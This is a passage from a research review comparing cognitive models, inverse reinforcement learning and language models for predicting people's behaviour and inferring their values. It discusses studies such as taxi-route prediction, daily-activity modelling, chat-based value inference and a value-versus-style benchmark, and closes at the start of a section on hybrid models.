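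This makes the size of a change hard to judge from the task alone. It depends on how far the new case lies from the nearest training data in the respects that affect people's choices. Replacing spaceships with magic carpets is a small change for a language model, however dramatic it looks, because the choices and rewards work in the same way and the model has learned that both are means of transport. A random forest trained on only one pair of prizes predicted poorly when the size of the prizes changed, although that change looks minor.

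The cognitive models also differed in quality. Economists have worked on theories of risky choice for decades, and prospect theory was designed to answer almost exactly the questions that Andrews and colleagues asked. The cognitive model compared with Centaur on the Maggie's farm task hardly worked at all. In Higashi's game, a Q-learning model with a population-level prior for each version would have been a fairer comparison.

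In the grocery case, the assistant has few observations of the woman and must decide what to do while the neighbour is in hospital, a situation unlike any in her records. These conditions are the hardest for both approaches. The case is closer to predicting choices between new gambles, where the economic models won, than to predicting the choices of Centaur's held-out participants. That advantage may not carry over to a cognitive model here, because the economic models won by being roughly right about how people combine prizes and probabilities, and no theory of how caring for others leads to visits, phone calls and cat food has been tested nearly as much. A language model has probably been trained on text about many people whose neighbours were in hospital.

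## Which approach does better on goal-directed and daily activity?

The choice experiments measured single decisions, such as pricing a gamble, but the grocery errand consists of many steps that make sense only together. On longer stretches of behaviour, models that assume people look ahead have usually predicted better than models that copy or count past actions, most clearly for driving routes. However, the rival predictors were often weak, and most models of daily life have only a reward function, with no goals or plans between it and the actions. Comparisons using them therefore test whether assuming that people look ahead improves prediction, but hardly test the rest of the hierarchy.

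### Guessing a player's target on Wikipedia

In the online game Wikispeedia, players are given two Wikipedia articles and try to get from one to the other by clicking links. The game suits research on goals because each player's target is recorded, which is rarely true of real errands. In 2018, *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* tested its model of people who plan with familiar routines on thousands of these games. Each routine consisted of finding the way to a well-known page, such as the one on the United States or Europe.

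Each model was given the first few clicks of a game and had to choose between the player's real target and a random page equally far from the current one, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning was right 62% of the time on average, and the version with routines was right 66% of the time.

Routines helped much more with predicting clicks than with predicting targets. When the model was given the target, they halved its loss on players' clicks in the training games. Perhaps many players go through the United States page whatever they are looking for, in which case that click is easy to predict but provides little information about the target. A model can therefore become much better at predicting actions while becoming only slightly better at inferring goals.

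Cundy and Filan split the games in half for training and testing but didn't separate the players, so some people may appear in both halves. This matters less than it usually would, because the model treats all players alike. They also didn't compare the model with a neural network, which is a bigger limitation. Their model did about as well as an earlier method that compares the wording of pages, and worse than a method with hand-made features that relied heavily on the text. The planner used the links between pages but not their content. Someone who clicks from milk to cattle is probably looking for something to do with farming, which a language model could easily infer.

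A simulated taxi driver who planned with routines gives a stronger reason for modelling them. With data from more trips, the standard model, which leaves routines out, gave more probability to a wrong answer about the driver's rewards. After five trips, it gave the true rewards a probability of less than 0.03. The model with routines gave them 0.55, even when it had to infer which routines the driver used. But the simulated driver planned exactly as that model assumes, and real drivers may not.

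### Living actors and moving objects

A more basic test is whether a model treats people, but not objects, as having goals. The psychologist Amanda Woodward devised a well-known version for infants. Suppose a girl walks to a cake on the left and ignores a bag on the right. Then the cake and the bag swap places. If she wants the cake, she should now go right. A suitcase that slid left the first time has no goal, so it should slide left again.

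AGENT, a 2021 benchmark, used animated scenes to compare how a model with a built-in planner and a learned theory-of-mind network handle new situations. The paper concluded that a model needs some representation of how agents plan, whether built in or learned.

Treger and Ullman (2025), in *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding*, tested how much a single concept can help. They trained two networks of the same design to predict whether an actor would go left or right, but one also received a label for whether the actor was animate. When tested on new actors, the network with the label was right almost every time, compared with 65% of the time for the network without it.

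Even with familiar actors and new objects, the second network reached only 75% after the same amount of training. The change of actors lowered its score by only about another ten percentage points, so most of its errors came from not learning the task properly rather than from failing to generalise to new actors.

The comparison was also uneven. In the training data, every animate actor followed its chosen object and every inanimate one repeated its path, so the animate or inanimate label determined the answer. In a fairer version, Treger and Ullman showed both networks two extra images indicating whether the actor could move by itself. They trained one network to classify actors as animate or inanimate with 320 examples, then trained it on the prediction task with another 640, and it was again almost always right. The other network had to learn everything at once, and reached 60% with 640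 examples, 74% with 1,280 and 85% with the largest dataset.

So dividing the task into steps helped even when both networks had the same images. But the researchers knew which concept governed the actors' behaviour because they had written the rule. Designers who model a real person don't have that advantage. In the grocery case, a model whose list of goals left out paid deliveries came to assign high probability to the wrong value.

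Treger and Ullman also gave a version of the task to 200 adults and to eight vision-language models not specifically trained for it. Each adult watched one video and chose which of two pictures showed what would happen next. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for people and for the newer model from each of four companies.

| | Living actor follows its object | Inanimate actor repeats its path |
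|---|---|---|
| People | 75% | 81% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 85% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63% | 90% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37% | 94% |

Qwen and Gemini were statistically indistinguishable from people on videos of both living and inanimate actors. GPT did well on living actors but only a little better than chance on inanimate ones. Claude usually expected a girl or a dog to go back to the same place, as a ball would. The other four models scored between 35% and 60%, which is close to guessing.

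The results for Qwen and Gemini support the case for end-to-end training, because these models distinguish actors with goals from objects even though nobody built that distinction in for this task. The scores for Claude and GPT suggest that a model can be very good at many other things and still not make this distinction reliably. All four companies' models have changed quickly, so the exact scores matter less than the differences between models. In every case, the model had to infer only that someone wanted a cake, a goal that could serve almost any value.

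### Programs instead of goals

*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* tests the idea that much behaviour can be predicted without inferring goals. In the researchers' method, a language model writes programs that could explain someone's behaviour. They compared this with asking a language model directly for the next action, and with a form of inverse planning in which a language model proposes the goals and beliefs.

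The experiments used two simulated worlds. In the first, agents moved around a grid and carried coloured blocks. Some agents followed one of ten scripts, such as patrolling the walls clockwise or taking a green block to a corner. Ten people also acted out the scripts from a description. In the second world, agents run by language models did household chores, such as clearing toys from a bedroom. The table gives each method's accuracy with its best-performing language model.

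| Behaviour to predict | Inferred programs | Language model alone | Inverse planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agents, several steps ahead | 52% | 34% | 20% |
| People in the same grid, several steps ahead | 33% | 18% | 16% |
| Household agents, next type of action | 54% | 33% | 5% |

The programs scored higher in every comparison, but these results are poor evidence against inverse planning in general. The grid had six possible actions, so random guessing would be right about 17% of the time, and inverse planning did no better than this when predicting people. With two of the three language models, it scored exactly zero on every task. In the household world, which had 19 possible types of action, it scored 5%, the same as guessing. Even a poor method would sometimes be right, so a score of zero suggests that inverse planning wasn't working properly with these small language models.

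The programs also beat behaviour cloning, in which a network learns to copy actions directly. In the grid, the researchers trained a network similar to ToMnet on 900 runs of the ten scripts, then tested it on another 100 runs of the same scripts. Having already seen the scripts should have helped the network. The program method had no training on them and watched only the start of each run, but it still predicted the agents' actions better.

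The researchers also moved scripted agents to a new grid after 20 steps and predicted their behaviour with the programs inferred in the first grid, without observing the agents again. The method's accuracy fell, but it still beat the other methods. This tests how well a method predicts the same agent in a new situation, which is easy to do with a program if the agent really follows a rule such as "keep to the wall".

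The programs predicted people's next actions about as accurately as 25 human judges did. The programs did better on repetitive behaviour, such as moving up until blocked and then down, but the judges did much better when the player had an aim, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. This difference matters for the grocery errand. The researchers suggest that more powerful language models might close the gap. Another possibility is that people succeed here because they infer the aim first, and that a program that doesn't include the aim has to be rewritten whenever the blocks are somewhere else.

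The ten players performed scripts they were given, so the experiment doesn't show how well programs capture what people choose to do, and it shows even less about what people value. The researchers say their work focuses solely on predicting actions.

### How much structure to impose

The same researchers varied how strictly they constrained the programs. In the loosest version, they told the language model only to assume that the agent switches between a few internal states. A moderate version defined those states explicitly but left the rest of the code open. The strictest version had the language model describe the states and the switches between them in words and then turn that description into code.

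They report that the strict version did as well as the others on scripted agents, that the moderate version was best for people, and that strictness made predictions of the household agents significantly worse. This makes sense, because a patrol consists of a few states, while someone looking for a plate may have to change plans when the cupboard is empty. But the detailed results support this pattern less than the summary suggests.

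| Behaviour and language model | Loose | Moderate | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, DeepSeek-Coder | 29.6% | 31.0% | 30.4% |
| People, DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 19.9% | 20.4% | 23.0% |
| People, Llama | 30.5% | 26.6% | 24.5% |
| Household agents, DeepSeek-Coder | 53.7% | 47.2% | 44.0% |
| Household agents, Llama | 43.9% | 42.6% | 51.0% |

The best version for predicting people was different for each of the three language models, and most of the gaps between versions were no bigger than the statistical uncertainty. For household agents, the strict version was the worst with one language model and the best with another. This evidence fits the view that the right amount of structure depends on how routine the behaviour is, but it doesn't establish that moderate structure is generally best. The language model's skill at writing code may matter just as much.

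### Taxi routes

Driving is a harder test than a small grid. In *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues model taxi drivers in Pittsburgh using more than 100,000 miles of GPS records. The model gives each stretch of road a penalty based on features such as its length, speed limit and turns, and learns from past routes how much each feature matters. It applies noisy rationality, in effect with $\beta = 1$, to whole routes instead of single turns. The feature weights are the same for every destination, so trips to the airport can help predict a trip to the hospital.

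| Method | Share of the route predicted correctly | Trips with at least 90% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Counting past turns | 62.5% | 30.1% |
| Assuming the fastest route | 72.5% | 44.0% |
| Learned costs | 82.6% | 61.0% |

The first method counts which way drivers turned at each junction in the past, taking some account of where they were heading. The second learns nothing about what drivers like, yet it beats the first by ten percentage points. The map has over 300,000 stretches of road, so even 100,000 miles of driving include few examples of most turns on the way to most destinations. The second method doesn't need those examples because it plans a route from the map. The economic models had a similar advantage when predicting the prices of new gambles.

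Learning what drivers care about adds another ten points. But a model that counts turns is a very simple predictor, and a modern sequence model trained on far more trips might learn the map from them. Ziebart and colleagues also don't say whether the drivers in the test data had other trips in the training data. Their model uses one set of weights for all drivers, so it describes a typical driver and could not have learned much about any one of them.

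The model can also infer a destination from the first part of a trip. By Bayes' rule, a destination becomes less probable when the drive so far would have been a detour on the way to it. Suppose the woman with the groceries has driven a stretch that cost her 5. Driving to the gym would have cost 10 from her home and would cost 9 from where she is now, so if she is going to the gym, she has wasted 4. Her neighbour's house was 12 from home and is now 7 away, so on the way there she has wasted nothing. If both destinations were equally likely at first, the odds are now about $e^4$, or 55 to 1, in favour of the neighbour. (This counts only the cheapest route to each place, whereas the full calculation adds up over all routes.)

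Both this method and Predestination, an older system that assumes drivers try to save time, located destinations in the taxi data significantly better than turn counting did. This is one of the few cases in which researchers could check the goals that inverse planning inferred for real people, because the records show where each trip ended. But the passenger usually chooses the destination, so even a perfect inference of the driver's goal would reveal nothing about the driver's values.

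The model has a final destination and a reward function but no intermediate goals. If the woman stopped at a supermarket on the way to her neighbour, the model would treat the stop as a detour. A model would need subgoals like those in Nakahashi's warehouse to explain the stop.

### Whole days

A person's day is harder to model than a drive because it has no single destination. Ziebart and colleagues made a first attempt with diaries from 12,248 participants in the American Time Use Survey. They sorted activities into 18 broad categories, trained their model on 80% of the data and tested it on the rest. Each participant keeps a diary for only one day, so the test diaries came from people who weren't in the training data.

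The paper measures how many bits it takes to describe a day with each model's help, where fewer is better. Uniform guessing needs 1,200.9 bits for a day of 288 five-minute steps. A Markov model, which predicts the next activity from the current one, needs 122.6, and the paper's own model needs 118.3. The Markov model typically gave the activity that came next a probability of 0.744, and the paper's model gave it 0.752. These probabilities are high mainly because someone who is asleep is usually still asleep five minutes later.

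The reward-based model's small lead over the Markov model may have little to do with rewards, because it used people's age and gender and the time of day, which the Markov model didn't. Both approaches also have trouble modelling how long activities last. In a simple Markov model, the chance of stopping is the same at every moment, so the shortest duration is always the most likely, but brushing one's teeth usually takes about 90 seconds.

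Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025) made a larger and better-controlled comparison in *Analyzing sequential activity and travel decisions with interpretable deep inverse reinforcement learning*. They used a Singapore travel survey in which each person reported a single day. They trained the models on 17,549 people and tested them on 4,387 others. The models had to produce a whole day for each new person in 96 steps of 15 minutes, given only facts such as age, income and type of employment.

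Their main method trains two networks against each other. One generates simulated days, and the other learns a reward function that helps it tell real days from generated ones. The first network learns to maximize this reward over the whole day. For comparison, they trained a network of the same design to copy people's choices step by step. They also tried a multinomial logit model, a standard tool in economics that adds up each factor's effect on each option's appeal.

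| Method | Share of the day predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Markov chain | 60.3% |
| Multinomial logit | 74.9% |
| Copying each step | 77.3% |
| Deep inverse reinforcement learning | 80.4% |

Inverse reinforcement learning beat the copying network by 3.1 percentage points, or about 45 minutes of the day, and the logit model by about 80 minutes. It was still wrong for almost five hours of the day. The lead over copying is the most informative result because the two networks had the same design and the same information. Liang and colleagues explain that people look ahead when they plan their day, and that a network trained on separate steps does not capture how the steps fit together.

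Another possible explanation is that training the networks against each other made the generated days more uniform than real ones, which alone would raise the score. The researchers generated each day by drawing activities at random from the network's probabilities, then counted how often they matched the real ones. Suppose 70% of similar people are at work at a certain time and 30% are at home. A network that has learned these frequencies exactly will match 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%, of people. A network that always predicts work will match 70%, although it is wrong about how people vary. A log loss, like the one used to test Centaur, would penalise this kind of overconfidence.

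Another result is compatible with either explanation. Liang and colleagues retrained the logit model on the probabilities from the inverse reinforcement learning network instead of on people's actual choices. Its accuracy rose from 75.0% to 77.5%, slightly above that of the copying network. The retrained model is still fairly simple, with coefficients people can read, but it closed nearly half of the original logit model's gap to the inverse reinforcement learning network.

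This is good evidence that a method that learns rewards can predict how held-out people spend their days at least as well as one that copies behaviour. It doesn't show how fast either method would learn about a particular person, since neither saw any of the test person's behaviour. It is also weak support for hierarchical cognitive models, because the reward function is a neural network with no goals or plans specified by a designer. The method's only assumption about mental steps is that people act for the sake of later rewards.

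The survey data would also limit any model of values. The researchers used only four kinds of activity besides travel: home, work, school and other. Taking groceries to a neighbour and going to a casino would both count as "other". A long day at work earns a high reward whether the person loves the job, needs the money or has no choice.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Context-aware inverse reinforcement learning for modeling individuals' daily activity schedules*, add information about land use and means of transport. They too report that their method beats a discrete choice model (the family that includes the logit) and several methods that imitate behaviour. They also test generalisability, which could mean to new people, new places or new circumstances. Their agreement with the Singapore study makes it less likely that the Singapore result was a fluke of one dataset, although the two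 methods are closely related and may share the same weaknesses.

### From routines and rooms to preferences

Some researchers use these methods to understand behaviour rather than forecast it. Banovic, Buzali and colleagues (2016), in *Modeling and Understanding Human Routine Behavior*, wanted to know which situations prompt people to act as they do, so that technology could help them change bad habits. They used by-products of an existing prediction algorithm to describe routines in two datasets. The routines they found predicted people's actions and agreed with earlier research. However, a model of a routine doesn't show whether the habit is bad, because that depends on what the person wants, as with the smoker who wishes to quit.

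Lin and Cook (2020), in *Analyzing Sensor-Based Individual and Population Behavior Patterns via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, inferred preferences from motion sensors in the homes of eight older people, four cognitively healthy and four with cognitive decline. The researchers treated each day as a path through the home and learned a weight for each of 14 features, such as time in the bedroom or activity near the kitchen sink. The healthy residents had stronger preferences for the living room and kitchen, while those with cognitive decline had a stronger preference for the bedroom.

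A classifier then used the weights to predict whether a resident had cognitive decline, and it was right 84% of the time. The researchers tested it by leaving out one case at a time. Each case was probably one of the 208 month-long samples. It can't have been a whole home, because testing on eight homes could give a score of 75% or 87.5% but nothing in between. If the cases were months, the classifier had usually been trained on other months from the same resident, and could have succeeded partly by recognising that person. Calling every month healthy would have been right 71% of the time, because the healthy residents supplied more of the data.

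Lin and Cook didn't compare their method with a predictor of behaviour, or with a classifier that used the raw time spent in each room, so it isn't clear that inferring rewards helped with the diagnosis. Their model also doesn't represent the goals that connect rewards to movements. For example, it has a weight for time at the stove but no variable for making dinner or for who will eat it.

The two features that best separated the groups were activity near the toilet and time spent there. The researchers point out that some residents with cognitive decline had other health problems and difficulty moving, which may have kept them in the bathroom longer. Staying longer for those reasons doesn't mean they valued being there, but the model records it as a preference because it can only explain staying in a place by a reward for being there.

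## What happens when values themselves are the target?

We can learn little about whether someone values caring for others from how long they spend near a toilet. A few research groups have tried to infer values directly. To check their inferences, they have used simulated agents whose values they chose, differences between groups of people, questionnaires, and people's own opinions of the results.

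### Simulated drivers and firefighters

Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divide the problem into two steps: learning what each value means in a particular setting, and then learning how much weight an agent gives it. In the grocery case, the first step would establish how far a delivery or a hospital visit counts as caring, and the second how much weight the woman gives to caring compared with her other values.

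Their running example is a driver with two routes and two values. Scores are negative because they represent costs in time and fuel.

| | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total with weights of 2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the city | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| By the highway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

The driver takes the highway, although efficiency has twice the weight of sustainability and the city route is more efficient. An observer could conclude from this choice only that efficiency has less than about 2.7 times the weight of sustainability (0.8 divided by 0.3).

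The weights also depend on the units. If we measured time in half-hours instead of hours, the efficiency scores would double and the same driver's weight on efficiency would halve. So a weight learned from driving can't simply be reused in the kitchen, where sustainability might be measured in packaging rather than fuel.

To learn what a value means, the method needs comparisons that include a degree. For two routes $\tau$ and $\tau'$ whose scores on one value are $A(\tau)$ and $A(\tau')$, the degree is

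$$y = \frac{e^{A(\tau)}}{e^{A(\tau)} + e^{A(\tau')}}$$

On efficiency, the city route scores 0.574 against the highway. The learner can recover the difference of 0.3 between the routes from this score, because $\ln(0.574/0.426) \approx 0.3$. If experts said only that the city route was more efficient, the learner couldn't recover the size of the difference, which it needs to weigh one value against another.

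Inverse reinforcement learning then estimates each agent's weights by adjusting them until a simulated agent makes the same moves as often as the observed one.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested this on simulated firefighters, who weighed professional practice against saving lives at any risk. The method recovered their weights to within about 0.002. The researchers also tested it on simulated drivers who weighed sustainability, comfort and efficiency when choosing routes through part of Shanghai's road network. The inferred weights reproduced the drivers' routes perfectly, but some of the weights were wrong. The table lists the weights for four of the ten drivers in the order sustainability, comfort, efficiency. The last column shows how often the learned model and the driver ranked two randomly chosen routes the same way.

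| True weights | Inferred weights | Agreement on random routes |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.15, 0.41, 0.45 | 95.0% |
| 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.13, 0.70, 0.18 | 98.3% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.54, 0.32, 0.14 | 97.8% |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.34, 0.35, 0.31 | 98.3% |

The first driver doesn't care about sustainability at all, but the model gives it 15% of the weight because fast roads in the simulation also save fuel, so several combinations of weights lead to the same routes. The mistake would show on a new road that scored 1 unit better on time, 4 units worse on fuel and the same on comfort. The driver would take it, since it is worth 0.67 to her. The model would predict that she avoids it, because its weights value the road at 0.447 − 4 × 0.148, or about −0.15.

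We can see this error only because the researchers set the weights themselves. Simulated agents make that possible, but these were also unusually easy to learn from. They acted on a weighted sum of values, exactly as the learner assumed. The learner received the frequencies of their moves, calculated from their decision rules, rather than a limited sample of trips. It also had thousands of exact comparisons (7,000 for each value in the driving simulation). Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues have yet to try the method on real sequences of decisions.

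They also assume that everyone in a society roughly agrees on what each value means. Experiments by Ponizovskiy and colleagues make this doubtful, because the same choice could express or oppose a value depending on what people believed about the choice.

### Altruism in two groups of players

In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) used real people but studied groups instead of individuals. They recruited 300 Americans, 190 who identified as White and 110 as Latino, to play a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked. Each player had a minute to make as many onion soups as possible alongside another cook, which was really a computer program. In the first round, the player's onions were close to the stove, while the other cook had to walk further. The player could help by passing an onion across a counter, but this left less time for making soup.

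Latino players passed 0.24 onions for every soup they delivered, and White players passed 0.14. The researchers had expected a difference in this direction, based on earlier research on altruism and collectivism. They used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate a reward function for each group. Both functions gave a high reward for onions in the player's own pot, but the one for Latino players gave a higher reward when the other cook had an onion.

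The researchers then tested whether the learned rewards carried over to new situations. In six new kitchen layouts, the program trained on Latino players always favoured sharing more than the one trained on White players. In a second test, each program repeatedly chose whether to keep its money or donate a unit to a poorer partner, and the program trained on Latino players gave more.

This is weaker evidence of generalisation than it sounds. The program doesn't connect onions with money on its own, so the researchers did this by hand, treating "the other cook has an onion" as a case of "the other agent has the resource" and transferring the learned reward. A program that gets more reward when its partner has money will tend to donate more. The researchers also compared the trained programs only with each other, not with people facing the same decision. The result shows that a reward function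 can be applied to a new task, but not that people who share onions also give away money.

The results are even less informative about individuals. The standard deviation within each group (0.28 for Latino players and 0.21 for White players) was more than twice the difference between the averages. If an assistant used the group's average as its estimate of a new player's altruism, it would often be wrong, and it would be judging her by her ethnicity. If it used the average as a population-level prior, her behaviour should quickly outweigh it.

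It is also unclear whether the game measured a value. In the second round, players moved to the harder side of the kitchen, where half of them received help. Those who received help then passed significantly more onions in the third round, while the others changed little. One minute of help is unlikely to have changed what people consider important in life. More plausibly, they were returning a favour or had learned what other players expected. Oliveira and colleagues measured only behaviour, so they can't distinguish these explanations.

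### Questionnaires as the answer key

Researchers most often measure an individual's values with a questionnaire. They collect people's scores and records of their behaviour, then train a model to predict the scores from the behaviour. *Predicting Demographics, Moral Foundations, and Human Values from Digital Behaviors* (2017) is an early example that used digital records. A language model can also attempt the prediction without this training.

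In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) used chats to try to infer the values of 20 people in their twenties. Each person chatted at least six times with a chatbot called Day, usually over several weeks, and sent it 159 messages on average. Day's instructions were to behave like a curious friend and didn't mention values. A language model then read each person's chats and filled in Schwartz's 57-question survey on their behalf, using the same six-point scale the person had used.

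The model's answers matched people's own exactly 30.1% of the time and were within one point 63.6% of the time. The second figure is less impressive than it looks. If people's answers were spread evenly over the scale, random guessing would be within one point 44% of the time, and always answering 4 would do so 50% of the time. Real answers cluster, so a constant guess does even better.

The table therefore includes weighted kappa, which corrects for this. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 if the model does no better than it would with its answers shuffled among the participants. Larger disagreements count more heavily.

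| Value | Exact match | Within one point | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humility | 28.6% | 58.7% | 0.48 |
| Achievement | 46.0% | 79.4% | 0.41 |
| Caring for close others | 47.6% | 76.2% | 0.33 |
| Protecting nature | 36.5% | 69.8% | 0.26 |
| Tradition | 19.0% | 54.0% | 0.15 |
| Power over resources | 22.2% | 49.2% | 0.11 |
| Self-direction in thought | 38.1% | 74.6% | 0.01 |

(The percentages correspond to 63 answers per value, although 20 people answering three questions would give 60, so the data may include an extra set of answers.)

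For self-direction in thought, the model was within a point three quarters of the time but could barely tell people apart. It could have done this well by predicting that everyone likes to form their own ideas. For humility, it was within a point less often but was much better at telling people apart. Kappa averaged about 0.25 across all nineteen values. For caring it was 0.33, which is modestly encouraging for the grocery case, though the estimate is rough with only 20 people.

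Yun and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.58 between the inferred and self-reported values. Some of that correlation could come from priorities that most people share. If nearly everyone ranks caring above power, a model that gives everyone the same ranking will get a positive correlation.

The questionnaire scores contain error too. Each value has three questions, and if they measure the same thing, a person's answers should agree. Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of this consistency, had a median of 0.72 across the values when people answered for themselves. If we treat alpha as the share of the variation in scores that is not random error, even a perfect measure of the value would correlate with the scores at only $\sqrt{0.72}$, or 0.85. For self-direction in thought, alpha was 0.18, which lowers this maximum to 0.42. The model's poor result for that value may therefore be partly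 due to error in the questionnaire.

High consistency doesn't make a score accurate, either. Someone who wants to see herself as caring can exaggerate her answers to all three questions. One participant thought people answer surveys partly to make themselves feel better. Another realised afterwards that she had misread some questions, and a third said Koreans like her tend to choose answers in the middle. A predictor trained on such scores would reproduce these habits along with the values.

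The language model made different mistakes. It tended to overestimate self-direction and underestimate tradition. It gave one man a low score for wealth partly because he had mentioned a cheap kebab. A participant who had never talked about national security rated its importance to him at 5 out of 6, but the model gave it a 2. Not mentioning a topic is poor evidence that someone doesn't care about it, so in such cases a model should stay close to what is typical of the population, as ToMnet did for blind agents, which couldn't act on their preferences.

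The model sometimes used indirect evidence well. It correctly predicted that another participant would answer 5 out of 6 on the same question, based on his strategy games, his reading about the risks of AI and his plans for law school. None of this evidence explicitly concerns national security, and a designer would be unlikely to list it in advance as a sign that someone values national security.

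### The person's own verdict

If questionnaires are unreliable, we could ask people whether the values inferred for them are right. Yun and colleagues showed each participant two unlabelled charts, one based on the person's own survey answers and the other on the language model's. Fifteen of the 20 participants thought the chart based on their own answers represented them better, and five preferred the model's.

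The overall preference for the survey's chart is only weak evidence against the model, because participants were in effect being asked whether they agreed with themselves. It is harder to tell why five preferred the model's chart. One woman had misread questions, so the model may have been more accurate for her. Others may have liked the more definite picture it gave.

A second test shows how easily people accept a description of themselves. A language model answered five questions in each participant's name, including one on what responsibility the wealthy have to society. Participants rated the answers without knowing that each came from one of four sources. The scores below run from 0 ("not like me at all") to 100 ("very much like me").

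| What the language model used | Score |
|---|---|
| The person's chats | 77 |
| The person's survey scores | 73 |
| Randomly chosen values | 51 |
| An attempt at the opposite of the person | 35 |

Answers based on random values still scored about halfway up the scale. Some participants said these answers were pleasant or general enough to suit almost anyone. So a system that has inferred nothing about people could still get a middling rating if it shows them only one description of their values. The informative result is the 26-point gap between answers based on chats and those based on random values.

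Even that gap isn't entirely about values, because participants were also rating style. The chats contained people's turns of phrase and details of their lives, such as one participant's fear of heights. Answers based on the survey scores, which were only nineteen numbers, did almost as well overall and slightly better on the question about wealth. This suggests that much of what the chats added was the way people spoke and details of their lives.

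Explanations create another problem because they can persuade people to agree with an inference, and that agreement then no longer tests whether the inference is right. After choosing between the charts, participants could read the model's reasons for each score. The man who had given national security 5 out of 6 read that it was "not really something I think about" and began to agree with the model. The model's only evidence was that he hadn't mentioned the subject, so he may simply have been persuaded by a fluent argument, though the model may also have detected something he had missed.

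The opposite error is also possible. One woman rated protecting nature 5 out of 6, but the model's estimate was 2. She agreed that she did little to protect it but insisted that she cared. The model may have been right about her behaviour and wrong about her values, or she may have been describing a value that she would like to have. Her insistence that she cares can't settle which is true, because it reflects the same view of herself as her questionnaire answers.

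Yun and colleagues say that they studied perceived rather than actual alignment. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026) distinguishes between whether users think a system understands what matters to them and whether they think its actions reflect it. An assistant could describe the woman's concern for her neighbour perfectly and still keep ordering cat food after his daughter had taken the cat.

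### Values or writing style?

A test can also use invented people, which avoids the uncertainty about real people's values. The benchmark by Ashkinaze and colleagues does this. An invented user's choices fit both a value and a matter of style until the benchmark separates the two. The eleven values include five from Schwartz's theory and six moral duties from the philosopher W. D. Ross, such as keeping faith and repairing past wrongs. Human raters helped select matters of style, such as formal or informal address, that most people would find shallow and in which neither option would seem better.

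The table shows how often each language model chose the option that matched the value. In the first column, the researchers only asked the model what the user would choose. In the second, they asked it to reason step by step, and in the third, they told it to follow the underlying value.

| Model | Simple question | Step-by-step reasoning | Told to follow the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40% | 37% | 44% |
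| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 34% | 30% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24% | 19% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 23% | 21% | 27% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 35% | 21% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 20% | 29% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 23% | 28% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 23% | 25% |
| Llama 3 8B | 37% | 30% | 36% |

All nine models date from April 2025 or earlier, so these rates may not hold for current ones.

More examples made no difference. The models followed the value 31% of the time after the fewest examples, and 30% after 20 or 40. This is expected because none of the examples helps to tell value from style. The rate therefore reflects what a model assumes without relevant evidence, which is why Ashkinaze and colleagues describe their test as a worst case.

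In an ordinary record, value and style would sometimes come apart, and one such occasion can matter a great deal. Suppose an observer starts with a probability of 0.3 that a user is choosing by value, and users follow their own rule 90% of the time. If the user then picks the option with the right value and the wrong style, the probability rises to

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.9}{0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.1} \approx 0.79$$

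The benchmark doesn't test whether language models would learn this quickly.

When the researchers specified which values the options expressed, the models could match options to values accurately, but they had trouble inferring the value behind a series of choices. Step-by-step reasoning may have made this worse, because the models' written reasons often focused on style.

Some values were much easier for the models than others. They followed tradition 51% of the time and universalism 42%, while the rates for keeping faith and self-improvement were among the lowest. The models did better with values they rated as distinctive and unpopular. If this exploratory finding holds up, caring for others could be one of the harder values to detect, since hardly anyone opposes it. Using several models as a jury might not help much, because pairs of models gave the same answer 74% of the time on average.

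We also don't know how well people would infer a user's values from past choices, as the models had to. The human participants who checked the materials had an easier task. They were told which value a user preferred, and they predicted the user's choice correctly 91% of the time. A score of 30% therefore shows that the models lean towards style, but not that they lean further than a person would.

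### Harder tests of an inferred value

None of these studies compares a hierarchical cognitive model with an end-to-end predictor on the values of the same held-out people. Their results can't substitute for that comparison, because recovering a simulated firefighter's weights to within 0.002 was a different and much easier task than agreeing with a questionnaire at a kappa of 0.33.

They do suggest stricter ways to check an inferred value. A person could choose between two unlabelled profiles, one inferred from her own record and the other from the record of someone of similar age and background. A vague or flattering profile would win only about half the time. This choice is harder than rejecting random or opposite values, because such similar people often care about much the same things. She should also choose before reading any explanation, so that it can't persuade her.

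Another check is to predict what she will do in a situation where the possible explanations of her past behaviour imply different actions. Suppose the neighbour's daughter takes over his shopping. If the woman had been delivering groceries because she cares about him, she might start to visit or phone. If she had wanted the exercise, she would probably walk somewhere else, and if someone had been paying her, she might look for another customer. Writing down these predictions in advance would give a researcher a fairer test than watching another month of deliveries. One visit would still show only that she cares about this neighbour. To show that she values caring for others, the researcher would have to predict her behaviour correctly with other people and in other parts of her life.

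## Can the two approaches be combined?

Hybrid models try to combine the advantages of both approaches. Researchers specify some of the mental steps, as in a cognitive model, and a neural network or language model computes the parts that are hard to write down. For example, the observer who misjudged the grocery errand used a sound rule to weigh the evidence, but her list of possible goals didn't include making a paid delivery. A language model would probably have suggested that goal, because its training text describes many kinds of errands.

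### A language model inside inverse planning

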